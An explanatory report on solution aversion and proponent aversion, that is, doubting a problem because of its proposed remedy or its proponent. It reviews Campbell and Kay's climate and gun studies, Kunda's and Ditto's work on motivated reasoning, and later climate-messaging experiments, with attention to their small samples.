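# Solution aversion and proponent aversion: doubting a problem because of its remedy or because of who proposes it

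## Two ways to doubt a problem

People sometimes judge whether a problem exists by more than the evidence for it. Some doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, which psychologists call solution aversion. Others doubt it because they dislike or distrust whoever raised it. This second pattern has no single name in the research literature, and this report calls it proponent aversion. Both appear in arguments about climate change, public health and crime, and both are forms of motivated reasoning, which psychologists have studied for decades.

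In an invented example, police in a small town recorded 212 burglaries two years ago and 250 last year. Councillor Vickers, whom half the town cannot stand, reads out these figures at a council meeting and proposes cameras on every residential street, paid for by a levy on each household. Many people at the meeting want neither.

The problem here is the rise in burglary, and the evidence is the police count. The remedy is the policy or behaviour that someone proposes in answer to a problem, in this case the cameras and the levy. The proponent is whoever asserts the problem or proposes the remedy, in this case Vickers. In other disputes the proponent can be a party, a ministry or a body of scientists.

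Joan has no opinion of Vickers, but she hates the thought of a camera outside her window. She goes home less convinced that burglary is rising than she would have been if the proposal had been free door locks. This is solution aversion, which means lowering one's belief in a problem because one dislikes the remedy associated with it. Martin has wanted cameras for years, but he thinks Vickers is a fraud. He doubts the figures because Vickers read them out, and he would have believed them from the fire chief. This is proponent aversion, which means lowering one's belief in a problem because one dislikes or distrusts the people who raise it or propose its remedy.

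Both definitions compare what a person believes with what the same person would have believed given a different remedy or proposer, which nobody can observe directly. Joan, for example, may just be hard to convince about crime figures. In real council debates the two aversions also tend to occur together, because the politicians a person dislikes usually propose things that person dislikes.

Joan's doubt differs from Martin's because cameras are not evidence of how many houses burglars entered last year, whereas a speaker's record can affect how far to trust a claim. Troy Campbell, one of the psychologists who named solution aversion, said in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) that, logically, a proposed solution "should not influence one's belief in the problem." But if Vickers has misreported figures before, Martin has a reason to want a better source.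 The definition of proponent aversion covers distrust as well as dislike, and whether the doubt occurs is a separate question from whether it is fair.

### Four judgements

People arguing about the cameras may disagree about any of four things, and they often switch between them within a sentence.

| Judgement | What a resident who rejects it might argue | Can rejecting it count as solution or proponent aversion? |
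|---|---|---|
| The problem is real | "The police just changed how they count." | Yes, if the remedy or the proponent prompted the doubt |
| The problem is severe | "It's 38 more, and mostly garden sheds." | Yes, on the same condition |
| The remedy would work | "Burglars will move one street over." | No |
| The remedy is worth its cost | "I'd rather lose a bicycle than be filmed for life." | No |

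Only the top two rows concern problem belief, which means how real or severe a person thinks a problem is. For climate change, it also includes how much the person thinks humans cause it. If Joan accepts that burglaries are up and finds it frightening, but still votes against the cameras, she has rejected a remedy without showing solution aversion. Campaigners for a policy tend to miss this and treat every opponent as someone who denies the facts.

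Doubts about a problem's severity are harder to interpret because they can also be doubts about the remedy. A resident who says burglary "isn't bad enough for cameras" is largely giving an opinion of cameras. A researcher can get a cleaner measure by asking for a number, such as how many burglaries the resident thinks there were last year, than by asking whether burglary is "a serious problem".

Doubt about a problem can also lead people to oppose its remedy. A resident who thinks, for good reasons or bad, that burglary rates are flat has reason to oppose paying for cameras. So a poll showing that opponents of cameras also doubt the burglary figures would not establish solution aversion, because the doubt may have come first. To establish it, researchers have to vary the proposed remedy and see whether belief in the problem changes.

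### Reasons one can defend

Most explanations of why a dislike of cameras would affect an estimate of burglary start from a review article by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal that people bring to a question. With an accuracy goal, they want the right answer, whatever it is. With a directional goal, they want a particular answer. Motivated reasoning in its broad sense covers both, but researchers now mostly use the term for reasoning in which the directional goal dominates.

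Accuracy goals change how people think. In one study that Kunda reviewed, Philip Tetlock had people judge guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to justify their verdict to others gave less undue weight to the evidence they heard first. The expectation helped only if they had it before hearing the evidence, which suggests that the goal affects how people take information in and not just how they report it. But trying harder to be right can make people reason worse if they lack a better method or trust a bad one.

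Kunda argues that directional goals influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference come to mind. Someone who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than failures, then builds a theory about why people with their temperament succeed. They look for a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, find one, and do not notice that their search was biased.

The need for a defensible case also limits how far people's wishes can change their beliefs. Kunda wrote that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits." In one experiment, Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong selected extraverts and introverts and led them to think that one or the other trait was good for them. Both groups shifted their view of themselves towards the desirable trait, but what they already knew about themselves limited the shift, so the extraverts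 still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did.

Joan cannot simply decide that burglary is flat, so she needs reasons to doubt the figures, and she can find several. Perhaps the police made reporting easier, or one gang burgled thirty houses and has since left. Perhaps a single year is too short to call a trend. A good statistician might raise any of these objections. Joan's reasoning is motivated because she would not have looked for them if Vickers had proposed door locks.

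It follows that some problems are easier to doubt than others. In their review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) write that motivated reasoning seems to be most common where information is ambiguous and easy to distort. They also cite evidence that people who meet overwhelming unwelcome information may reach a tipping point and stop resisting it. A rise from 212 to 250 leaves Joan plenty of room for doubt, but she would have much less if burglars had broken into every house on her street.

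### Asking more of bad news

Motivated scepticism is a narrower idea, that people demand more or better evidence for unwelcome conclusions than for welcome ones. Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave the classic demonstration, which used a strip of paper, in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). The psychologist Dan Gilbert described it in a newspaper column, which Decision Science News reproduced in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

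Ditto and Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip. Some had heard that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. People in the second group watched the strip much longer before accepting the result.

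Gilbert's column also covered a task by the same researchers that involved no medical threat. Participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards one at a time, stopping whenever they felt sure. The information was damning. People who liked the student kept turning cards, apparently hoping to find something kind to say, while people who disliked the student stopped after a few. This is close to Martin's position, since participants' feelings about a person set their standard of proof.

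Molden and Higgins report in *Motivated Thinking*, a handbook chapter, that people came up with more alternative explanations for why evidence might be unreliable when the result was unwelcome. Participants evaluated the evidence much less critically when researchers kept their minds busy with something else, so the scepticism seems to take effort.

For a follow-up published in 1998, Ditto and several colleagues invented an enzyme called TAA and told every participant that he or she had tested positive for it. Half learned that TAA was good for their health and half that it was bad. The researchers also varied the test's supposed false positive rate, which was either 10 per cent or 0.05 per cent. People who got good news rated the test as highly valid at either rate. People who got bad news largely dismissed the less reliable test and rated the nearly perfect one as only somewhat more valid.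 Their doubts about a test that errs one time in ten were sensible enough. The bias shows in the absence of those doubts among people who got good news, and in how little a two-hundredfold reduction in the error rate increased the trust of people who got bad news.

Ditto says in *Why don't we care about facts*, a page from the UCI School of Social Ecology, that people think they reason like scientists "but they really think like attorneys."

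One serious objection to reading these results as wishful thinking is that a diagnosis of enzyme deficiency is surprising as well as unwelcome. Most people believe they are healthy, and it is reasonable to look twice at a surprise. As early as the 1970s, critics argued that prior beliefs alone could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the difficulty, which still remains, as a problem of observational equivalence, because what people want to be true is usually also what they already believe, and either could produce the same answers.

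Some experiments partly avoid this problem. Molden and Higgins cite Ziva Kunda's 1987 study, in which men and women read an article linking caffeine to serious health problems in women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little, and men showed no such pattern. When a similar article described only mild problems, the difference among the women disappeared. This looks like a response to threat, though heavy coffee drinkers who feel fine also have some reason to doubt a serious danger. In a more direct attempt, published in 2024, Celniker and Ditto asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they favoured it. The participants then rated the methods of a made-up study of that policy, some without knowing its result. Hutmacher and colleagues report that beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias. They add that the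 separation is still open to dispute, since people may hold a belief because they want it to be true.

### Where the names come from

The general mechanism was more than twenty years old when Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, both then at Duke University's business school, applied it to remedies. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) introduced the term in four studies on environmental science and crime. In a later blog post with the same title, Campbell defined it as the idea that people are motivated to deny problems, and the scientific evidence for them, when they are averse to the solutions. He proposed that it also explains denial of private troubles, such as failing health or money problems. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the "solution aversion" response to climate science* (2014) fairly called it "a new name for an old climate-politics phenomenon," though Campbell and Kay added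 a controlled test.

"Proponent aversion" has no such history. It is a descriptive label, modeled on "solution aversion", for effects that researchers study under several other names. Political scientists write about out-party cues, which signal that the opposing party holds a position. Source derogation means disparaging the person who delivers an unwelcome message. Reactive devaluation means valuing an offer less because an adversary made it. Studies of these effects mostly measure support for a proposal or respect for a speaker, and only some also test whether people stop believing in the problem.

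### How researchers test for it

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a short text and then ask everyone the same questions. In a hypothetical experiment with 400 residents who all dislike cameras, half read the burglary figures with the camera proposal attached, and half read the same figures with the offer of free locks. If 52 per cent of the camera group and 64 per cent of the locks group believe that burglary is rising, the estimated effect of the remedy is the gap of 12 points. Random assignment should spread stubborn and trusting people about equally across both groups. With only 30 people in each group, however, the same gap would amount to about four people, and chance could easily produce it.

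Researchers often recruit participants through websites that pay small sums for answering surveys, because this is quick and cheap. Such a convenience sample is not a random sample of the population, so the size of the effect may be different among people who never take paid surveys. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair.

Researchers who preregister a study file a dated public record of their predictions, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. Without this record, a team that finds no gap among all residents can try homeowners, then women, then people over fifty, and report the one group where a gap appears as though it had expected that result. Preregistration lets readers see which results the team predicted, though it does not prevent such searching.

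A very large share of this work concerns Republicans and Democrats in the United States, partly because researchers need to know in advance who will dislike a remedy or a speaker, and they can make a good guess from a single question about party. Hutmacher and colleagues note that these party identities have led to motivated reasoning on topics as different as gun regulation, capital punishment and climate policy. Many of the researchers also work at American universities, and the large paid survey sites have many American members.

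Party affiliation is a convenient but imperfect measure of what people think of a remedy. Gun regulation divides Americans by party, but it is a much less prominent and less polarised subject in many other countries, so a result that depends on that divide may not appear there. Even in the United States, some conservatives strongly favour climate policy and some liberals strongly oppose it. Researchers will misclassify these people unless they also ask participants what they think of the remedy itself.

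## Solution aversion: the four original studies

Campbell and Kay ran one survey and three experiments for their 2014 paper, with 120 to 198 people in each. They sorted people by party in the earlier studies and asked participants directly about free markets and gun laws in the later ones. One pair of results, 64 per cent against 17, became well known, although other figures from the same experiment measure belief in the problem more cleanly.

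### From a problem to a doubt

Campbell and Kay proposed that when people hear about a problem, a remedy comes to mind, either because a speaker has just named it or because years of public argument have linked the two. In the United States, the familiar remedies for climate change are emission limits and carbon taxes (HuffPost, 2014). In Campbell and Kay's account, if the remedy clashes with something people value, such as free markets, believing in the problem becomes uncomfortable because it seems to commit them to the remedy, and their belief in the problem weakens.

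A remedy that offends one group may hardly trouble another, so the model also predicts which groups will doubt which problems. It predicts that free-market conservatives will doubt problems that seem to call for regulation, and that supporters of gun control will doubt problems that seem to call for more guns.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, explained the idea with a medical comparison in a column for the Bangor Daily News (2014). A patient whose doctor prescribes a year of gruelling treatment may question the diagnosis and ask for a second opinion, while one who only has to take a pill may do neither. But a second opinion is much less trouble than a year of treatment, so a patient can sensibly want one without thinking the diagnosis any less likely. The patient shows solution aversion when the prospect of treatment leads him to believe that he is well.

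People can also escape the discomfort by accepting the problem and still opposing the remedy, as Joan could with burglary and cameras. NeuroLogica Blog's *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014) explained why people tend not to, using an idea that Campbell and Kay took from existing psychology. People prefer their beliefs to support one another. Believing that a problem is serious but its remedy is bad leaves them with an unresolved dilemma, which they can remove by denying the problem.

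The blog also reproduced an email from a climate sceptic who divided the subject into three propositions: the earth is warming, carbon dioxide is the cause, and the threat is serious enough to need a response. The correspondent wrote that most sceptics accept the warming, quibble about carbon dioxide, and oppose a response because it would be useless or harmful. Their opposition to a response is only a judgement about the remedy, so if solution aversion affects these sceptics, it should appear in their quibbling about carbon dioxide.

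### Frightening problems and frightening remedies

Earlier researchers had also explained climate denial by motive, but one common account attributes it to fear of the problem itself. People refuse to believe the planet is warming because they cannot bear the thought. In its coverage of the paper, VICE News mentioned studies suggesting that fear drives conservatives' decisions more than liberals', and an experiment by a Yale psychologist in which conservatives became more liberal after imagining that they had superpowers. On this view, conservatives deny climate change more often because they are more easily frightened.

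System justification theory offers a related account. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* describes the theory, in which people want to see existing social arrangements as fair, good and inevitable, even when those arrangements harm them. Environmental problems can look like a threat to the whole system, so people who want to defend it may deny the problems. The paper reports a replication that found limited and mixed evidence that people accept environmental action more readily when it seems to have the system's approval. Kay has also studied system justification, and he and Campbell offered solution aversion as a complement to earlier theories.

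These accounts lead to different predictions. If people doubt warming because the warming itself frightens them, changing the remedy should not change their belief. If they doubt it because they dislike the remedy, a more agreeable one should raise their belief, and liberals should also deny problems when a remedy offends them. Campbell and Kay tested these predictions by varying the remedy but not how frightening the problem was, so their results cannot rule out that fear of the problem also matters. Kunda's caffeine study, in which heavy coffee drinkers resisted news of a serious danger but not of a mild one, suggests that it sometimes does.

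### Study 1: party, warming and the economy

The 189 survey participants said whether they agreed with a scientific estimate of global warming and how likely they thought it was that humans were causing climate change. They also judged how the remedies for climate change would affect the economy and rated their belief in free markets.

According to passages from the paper quoted on NeuroLogica Blog, 60 per cent of Republicans and 80.85 per cent of Democrats agreed with the science. Those percentages fit a sample of 95 Republicans and 94 Democrats. On the question about human causation, Republicans averaged 4.83 and Democrats 6.49. That gap is larger than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary, so the parties differed more on the cause of climate change than the agreement figures alone would indicate.

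Republicans also scored much higher than Democrats on belief in free markets, at 82 against 59. On average, Republicans expected climate remedies to hurt the economy and Democrats expected them to help it, with a gap of about half a standard deviation. Copies of the economic figures may be missing minus signs. The blog's copy gives the averages as 0.42 for Republicans and 0.55 for Democrats, but the result makes sense only if Republicans averaged −0.42.

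Campbell and Kay then ran a mediation analysis to test whether expected economic harm from climate policy could account for the link between party and doubt about climate science. If Republicans and Democrats who both expect such harm differ less over the science than Republicans and Democrats do in general, economic beliefs may account for part of the party gap. The results were consistent with this, and Campbell and Kay concluded that Republicans' greater scepticism "may be partly attributable" to a clash between their values and the best-known remedies.

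The survey cannot show which belief came first. A Republican who already thinks warming is trivial will naturally expect carbon taxes to do more harm than good. Or both beliefs may come from the same source, such as a radio programme on which he heard that scientists exaggerate the warming and that carbon taxes will ruin the country.

### Study 2: regulation or green technology

Campbell and Kay ran an experiment with 121 Republicans and Democrats to test whether a proposed remedy affects belief in the problem. Everyone read that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expected temperatures to rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1.8 degrees Celsius) in the twenty-first century, and that humans were responsible for global climate change. Some also read a recommendation that the United States impose restrictive regulations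 on greenhouse gases, while others read that the country could profit by leading the world in green technology. All then answered questions about the rise in temperature, the human contribution and whether humans could fix the problem.

About 80 per cent of Democrats agreed with the science whichever remedy they read about, but Republicans' answers depended heavily on the remedy. Only 40 Republicans took part, and the published percentages fit just one split, with 22 reading about green technology and 18 about regulation.

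| What Republicans agreed with | After reading about green technology (22 people) | After reading about regulation (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures will rise at least as much as the statement predicted | 55% (12 people) | 22% (4 people) |
| The science, on an item that did not ask about fixing the problem | 68% (15 people) | 33% (6 people) |
| The science, on an item that also asked whether humans could fix the problem | 64% (14 people) | 17% (3 people) |

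Sunstein's column gave the famous numbers in the bottom row as the shares of Republicans who agreed with the IPCC, but the item also asked whether humans could fix the problem. A Republican who accepted that humans are heating the planet could still say no because he thought regulation futile. On the narrower item the gap falls from 47 points to 35, a difference that reflects a net change of three people in the regulation group and one in the green technology group. The 35-point gap is still large, and it is the better one to quote for agreement with the science. Duke Today led with the temperature question, which is also a fair choice because it asks for a specific quantity.

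With groups this small, chance could have made the gaps much larger or smaller than they would be among Republicans generally. A standard calculation puts the plausible range for the temperature question at about 4 to 61 points. By a simple comparison of the two percentages, the temperature result is statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. It would not have been significant if one of the twelve Republicans in the green technology group had answered the other way. The three rows also come from the same 40 people, so they are not three separate confirmations.

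Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With groups this size, a gap is significant only if it is roughly 30 points or more. If the true gap were 15 points, an experiment like this would produce a significant result about one time in six, and the gap in that result would be at least about twice the real one. Study 2 is therefore reasonable evidence that the remedy affected Republicans' answers, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much.

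Another difficulty is that a remedy also gives a clue about who is recommending it. A call for restrictive regulation sounds like it comes from a Democrat, while a call to profit from green technology could easily come from a Republican businessman. Some of the 18 Republicans who read about regulation may have been reacting as Martin did to Councillor Vickers, in which case part of the result is proponent aversion. Campbell and Kay limited this problem by citing the IPCC for the temperature figure in both versions. But a reader who sees the IPCC's figure next to a call for regulation may well conclude that the IPCC wants regulation too.

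*Controversy matters* tested whether scientists lose credibility by recommending policies. Participants read a newspaper opinion piece by a Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions he only described the dangers. In others he also suggested a law to warn the public, or a law to regulate the problem and mandate solutions. Comparing the versions shows whether the remedy he backs changes how much readers trust him. If it does, readers who distrust him may discount his facts without having any strong feeling about the remedy. Fully separating solution aversion from proponent aversion takes an experiment that varies the speaker and the remedy independently.

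It is also possible that participants' beliefs did not change at all. A Republican who has just read about new regulation may express doubt about warming as a protest, much as a voter who dislikes the president might tell a pollster that the economy is terrible. On a short survey, such a protest looks the same as a real loss of belief.

### Study 3: air pollution among Republicans

Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is "about ideology not about party membership." If he is right, it should appear within a single party. Study 3 had 120 participants, all Republicans, and dealt with air pollution instead of climate. Participants read strong warnings from the American Lung Association, a health charity, paired with either a free-market remedy or government regulation, and judged how likely people were to develop health problems from pollution. They also reported how strongly they believed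 in free markets.

Republicans with strong free-market beliefs accepted the health warnings more readily when a market-friendly remedy came with them. The choice of remedy made less difference to Republicans who cared less about free markets. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning here that the size of the remedy's effect depended on how strongly a person believed in free markets.

Study 3 is a closer test of the model than Study 2 because it measured the value that, according to the model, clashes with the remedy. All the participants belonged to the same party, so a difference between Republicans and Democrats cannot explain the result. The study also extends the finding to a problem that Americans argue about less than climate change.

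Campbell and Kay could not assign free-market beliefs at random. Republicans who hold them strongly may also follow politics more closely or trust health charities less, and either trait could make them react more sharply to talk of regulation. The sample was also small. Each of the 120 participants read one of two texts, and dividing both groups into stronger and weaker believers in free markets would leave about 30 people in each of four cells. In such a design, the margin of error on the interaction is twice that on the overall effect of the remedy. Study 3 is therefore better evidence for the direction of the pattern than for its strength.

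### Study 4: guns and intruders

So far only Republicans had shown any sign of solution aversion, which would also fit the view that conservatives are especially prone to denying facts. For the last study, Campbell and Kay wanted a problem with a remedy that liberals would dislike, so they chose intruder violence, meaning violence by criminals who break into people's homes. They recruited 198 people, some of whom supported gun control and some gun rights. (Duke Today gave the size of the largest experiment as 188.) Each participant read either an article in which tighter gun laws would reduce the violence or one in which they would make it worse.

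Gun control supporters rated intruder violence as a more severe problem after reading that tighter gun laws would reduce it. NeuroLogica Blog printed the two average severity scores as 0.21 for the article that favoured gun control and 0.55 for the article against it, which seems to reverse the finding. Here too a minus sign seems to have been dropped, since the 0.55 must have been negative to match the direction Campbell and Kay reported.

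Gun rights supporters showed the opposite pattern, with slightly lower severity ratings after the article that favoured gun control. But the difference had a *p*-value of .681, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three, so it is no evidence of an effect. IFLScience nonetheless reported that the effect ran both ways, and HuffPost reported that people rejected the data if it did not support their position on guns, without limiting the claim to one side.

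A more serious objection than the small samples is that the gun control supporters' result could have arisen without any wish to escape an unpleasant remedy. One article included the argument that loose gun laws cause more deaths, which is a reason to favour gun control but also information about how deadly break-ins are. Readers who believe it should think the problem more severe, and gun control supporters are more likely to believe it because it matches what they already think. Supporters who read the opposing article could also have judged its argument about guns to be wrong and so trusted its account of the violence less.

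Study 4 shows that liberals' view of a problem can change with the politics of the text around it, which counts against the idea that only conservatives respond this way. It is weaker evidence that dislike of the remedy caused the change. A better-controlled version would give everyone the same account of the violence and vary only a final sentence that recommends a policy and makes no claims about deaths.

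### Why two groups did not react

Democrats showed no significant effect in Study 2, and gun rights supporters showed none in Study 4. If everyone is prone to solution aversion, both results need explaining.

Campbell explained the Democrats' result by saying that the free-market remedy did not offend them. It was still a way of repairing the environment, which Democrats care about, and he told VICE News that most Democrats agree with some free-market ideas. Study 1 partly supports him, since Democrats averaged 59 on its free-market measure, which was lower than Republicans but far from hostile. A remedy that Democrats really disliked, such as giving polluting companies immunity from lawsuits, might have had more effect. Democrats also had less room to increase their agreement with the science, because about 80 per cent of them already agreed with it. With roughly 40 Democrats reading each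 text, the experiment could also have missed a real gap of 10 or 15 points.

The same reasoning can apply to the gun rights supporters. Protecting one's home is one of the main arguments for owning a gun, so they have reason to take intruder violence seriously whatever policy an article recommends. This explanation is plausible, but researchers could explain any group's lack of reaction after the fact by saying that the remedy was not unpleasant enough. The prediction stays testable only if they measure dislike of each remedy before they look at what people believe about the problem.

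### Lower belief or higher belief?

Each of the three experiments compared a welcome remedy with an unwelcome one, and no participants read about the problem without a remedy. The unwelcome remedy may therefore have lowered belief in the problem, which is solution aversion, or the welcome one may have raised it, which is a different effect.

The closest thing to a baseline is Study 1, where 60 per cent of Republicans agreed with the science without reading about any particular remedy. In Study 2, 55 to 68 per cent agreed after reading about green technology, and 17 to 33 per cent after reading about regulation. Regulation therefore seems to have lowered belief, while green technology had little effect, but the two studies used different samples. The comparison also fits the model awkwardly. If Republicans already think of regulation whenever they hear about climate change, mentioning it should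 have changed little, and offering green technology should have made the big difference.

In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) called the upward effect solution attraction, which means exaggerating a problem's severity because its remedy suits one's politics. They chose issues on which liberals and conservatives did not initially differ, then attached liberal or conservative remedies to them. Across four experiments the two sides moved apart, which they attributed to aversion and attraction together. One experiment also suggested that people's belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense plays a part.

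These experiments measured salience, meaning how important or worrying people find an issue and how much priority they think it deserves. Salience is closely related to how severe people think a problem is, but less so to whether they think it exists. Someone who gives an issue lower priority after reading about a bad remedy may simply have concluded that nothing useful can be done about it.

### How the findings travelled

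Campbell was a doctoral student when his research was third on the front page of the discussion site Reddit on 6 November 2014, according to Duke Today's *Going Viral With Research* (2014). Pacific Standard's *The 30 Top Thinkers Under 30* later called the announcement of the research Duke's most viewed press release and counted more than 1,400 comments on Reddit. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* also covered the work.

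Campbell and Kay had written that dislike of remedies might partly account for Republican scepticism, but media accounts made stronger claims. Newsmax, a conservative news site, ran the headline "Research reveals root of GOP aversion to climate science," according to Physics Today's survey of the coverage. Sunstein told readers that the researchers had tested "a large number of participants," but only 40 of those in the experiment were Republicans. He also wrote that they had found "powerful evidence" that hostility to costly regulation motivates many climate sceptics.

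Andrew Revkin of the *New York Times* drew a different lesson. He had complained for years that campaigners and some scientists mixed climate science with their favourite energy policies, sometimes in a single sentence, and he thought this had deepened the political divide. Campbell also partly blamed communicators. He told HuffPost that conservatives could not see themselves in the usual story about climate change, and he suggested linking the subject to innovation or to protecting America.

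Chris Mooney of the *Washington Post* thought the paper helped to explain conservative doubt about climate change, but he warned against assuming that praise for clean energy as a free-market remedy would reduce the political divide. Study 2 measured participants' answers minutes after they read a short text. Outside an experiment, a Republican who hears one speaker praise green technology will soon hear another demand a carbon tax.

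Campbell and Kay wanted further research with larger samples and more specific methods. They had recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies science communication, argued on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that samples of Mechanical Turk workers are invalid for testing ideas about political conflict over risks and facts. He still told VICE News that the paper was "a very solid piece of research," but said researchers now needed to find out which laboratory effects they could reproduce in the field.

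## Later tests of solution aversion on climate

When Kahan asked for better evidence, he had already run a much larger experiment. In the summer of 2011, three years before Campbell and Kay named solution aversion, he and several colleagues showed people in the United States and England different remedies for climate change and then measured what they thought of the science. One could easily conclude from Campbell and Kay's paper that a speaker who wants a doubtful audience to accept a problem should lead with a remedy the audience likes. Kahan's results, and most later ones, are relevant to that advice.

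Several of the best-known studies vary the remedy or measure belief in the problem, but not both, so they test that advice only indirectly.

### Geoengineering or emission limits

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues described the experiment in a 2012 working paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, and published it in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. They wanted to test Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people credit or dismiss evidence about a risk according to how well it fits their group's view of how society should run. One person's opinion about climate change has no practical effect on the climate, but holding an opinion their group rejects can damage their standing with people they depend on.

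The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,500 adults in each country. The researchers dropped anyone who finished in under six minutes, which left 1,431 Americans and 1,398 English participants. They used a questionnaire to sort people by their values. Hierarchical individualists accept social ranks, want government to leave people alone and tend to admire industry. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and more collective action, and tend to distrust industry.

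All participants read the same article, which the researchers had assembled from two real papers and attributed to an invented journal. It reported that carbon dioxide stays in the air longer than scientists had thought, so even the planned limits on emissions would not prevent serious harm. Before reading the article, each participant read one of three news stories. In one, an invented academy of geophysical scientists responded to the article by demanding stricter emission limits than the United Nations had approved. In another, the same academy called for more investment in geoengineering, large-scale technology to counteract warming, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The control group read about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights.

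Because the same academy proposed both remedies, this design comes closer than Campbell and Kay's Study 2 to changing the remedy while keeping the proponent constant. But the story on emission limits showed smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, and the one on geoengineering showed carbon scrubbers in a mountain wilderness, so some of the effect may have come from the pictures.

Kahan and his colleagues asked participants how valid they found the article, for example whether its authors were biased and whether computer models could be trusted. They also measured problem belief by asking whether the earth was warming, whether humans were causing it and how dangerous it was.

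Hierarchical individualists rated the article's validity 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the story on emission limits, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. The gap between the two groups was therefore about 0.37 standard deviations smaller after the geoengineering story. This is a modest reduction, since people well towards the two ends of the value scales differed by roughly 1.4 standard deviations across the whole experiment.

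However, the groups were about as far apart after reading the geoengineering story, about carbon scrubbers, as after reading the control story, about traffic lights. In the American sample, the story about emission limits pushed them further apart than the control story did. These results therefore support advice to keep an unwelcome remedy out of the conversation better than they support advice to add a welcome one.

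Belief in climate change itself changed even less, and the gap between the two groups on this measure did not differ significantly from one story to another. On average, people who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, by 0.13 standard deviations. This counts against a common worry that talk of a technical fix makes the public complacent.

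Kahan and colleagues answered the point about the control group by arguing that real life has no control condition, because people hear about climate science while they are arguing over what to do. This is a fair reply, and it makes the comparison between the two remedies the most important one. But even in that comparison, only the judgement of a single article shifted significantly.

Campbell and Kay found no solution aversion among Democrats. In Kahan's experiment, however, egalitarian communitarians, the group on the left, trusted a climate study less when scientists responded to it with geoengineering than when they called for emission limits. They may have disliked geoengineering, or the call for emission limits may have made the comparison group unusually trusting of the study. Either way, a speaker who addresses everyone at once and leads with geoengineering gains some trust from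 one side and loses about as much from the other.

Andy Skuce (2015) raised another objection to the experiment in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, published on the climate website Skeptical Science. Skuce argued that the geoengineering story was unrealistic. Kahan and his colleagues describe geoengineering in their abstract as a supplement to restrictions on emissions, but in the news story the scientists recommend it as an alternative to stricter limits. Hierarchical individualists might have found the remedy much less attractive if it had come with deep emission cuts.

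### Free-market messages

The later study closest to Campbell and Kay's is *Improving Climate Change Acceptance Among U.S. Conservatives Through Value-Based Message Targeting* (2017), by Graham Dixon, Jay Hmielowski and Yanni Ma. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that had Dixon on its podcast to discuss the study, the main finding was that messages highlighting free-market solutions made conservatives more accepting of climate change.

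The experiment also included a message about the scientific consensus. Rode and Ditto report in their review of experiments, *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, that this message did not significantly raise belief in climate change, but it did not make conservatives more doubtful either. If both results hold up, what a speaker proposes to do about warming can matter more to conservatives than the scientific consensus.

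However, a free-market message names a remedy, praises a value that conservatives hold, and suggests that the speaker shares their politics. Any of these could make an audience more receptive, but only the first concerns solution aversion.

Other researchers found such messages less effective. Jack Zhou of Duke University asked Republicans to read a paragraph, attributed to a fictional source, that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty relief or preparation for natural disasters. Zhou (2016) reported on the website RealClimate that participants became more opposed to government action, less willing to act themselves and more certain of their views. These results show that mentioning free markets in a message about climate change is not enough to win Republicans over, but most of the answers concern remedies, so they do not show that anyone's belief in warming fell.

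McCright and colleagues (2016) measured beliefs about climate change more directly. Four positive ways of presenting the case for action had little or no effect on belief in climate change, but a message denying climate change reduced belief in it. Opponents will probably reply to a campaigner who leads with an agreeable remedy, and their reply may have more effect than the campaigner's message.

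### A tax or an offset

Rode and Ditto review Campbell and Kay's work and a 2010 paper by Hardisty and colleagues together under the heading of policy framing. The 2010 experiments are very good evidence that Republicans disliked a climate remedy, and are often the first example of this that readers encounter.

In one later test, 337 Americans chose between two airline tickets. The more expensive ticket included a charge to pay for reducing carbon dioxide. Half the participants read that the charge was a carbon tax and half that it was a carbon offset, and the text was otherwise identical.

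| Who chose the dearer ticket | Charge called an offset | Charge called a tax |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 58% | 26% |

An earlier experiment with 245 people, which used petrol, electricity and computers as well as flights, produced an even bigger drop among Republicans, from 53 to 13 per cent. The price differences were small, such as $345 versus $352 for a ticket from New York to Los Angeles.

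The researchers also asked people to write down their thoughts as they chose. Under the tax label, Republicans tended to think first of reasons for the cheaper ticket. Reasons that come to mind early tend to crowd out later ones, so the order affected the balance of arguments and then the choice. This explanation is close to Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. In a further experiment, the researchers told some participants to begin with reasons for the more expensive ticket. Only 46 per cent of the Republicans given this instruction followed it, but among participants who did, the party difference under the tax label disappeared.

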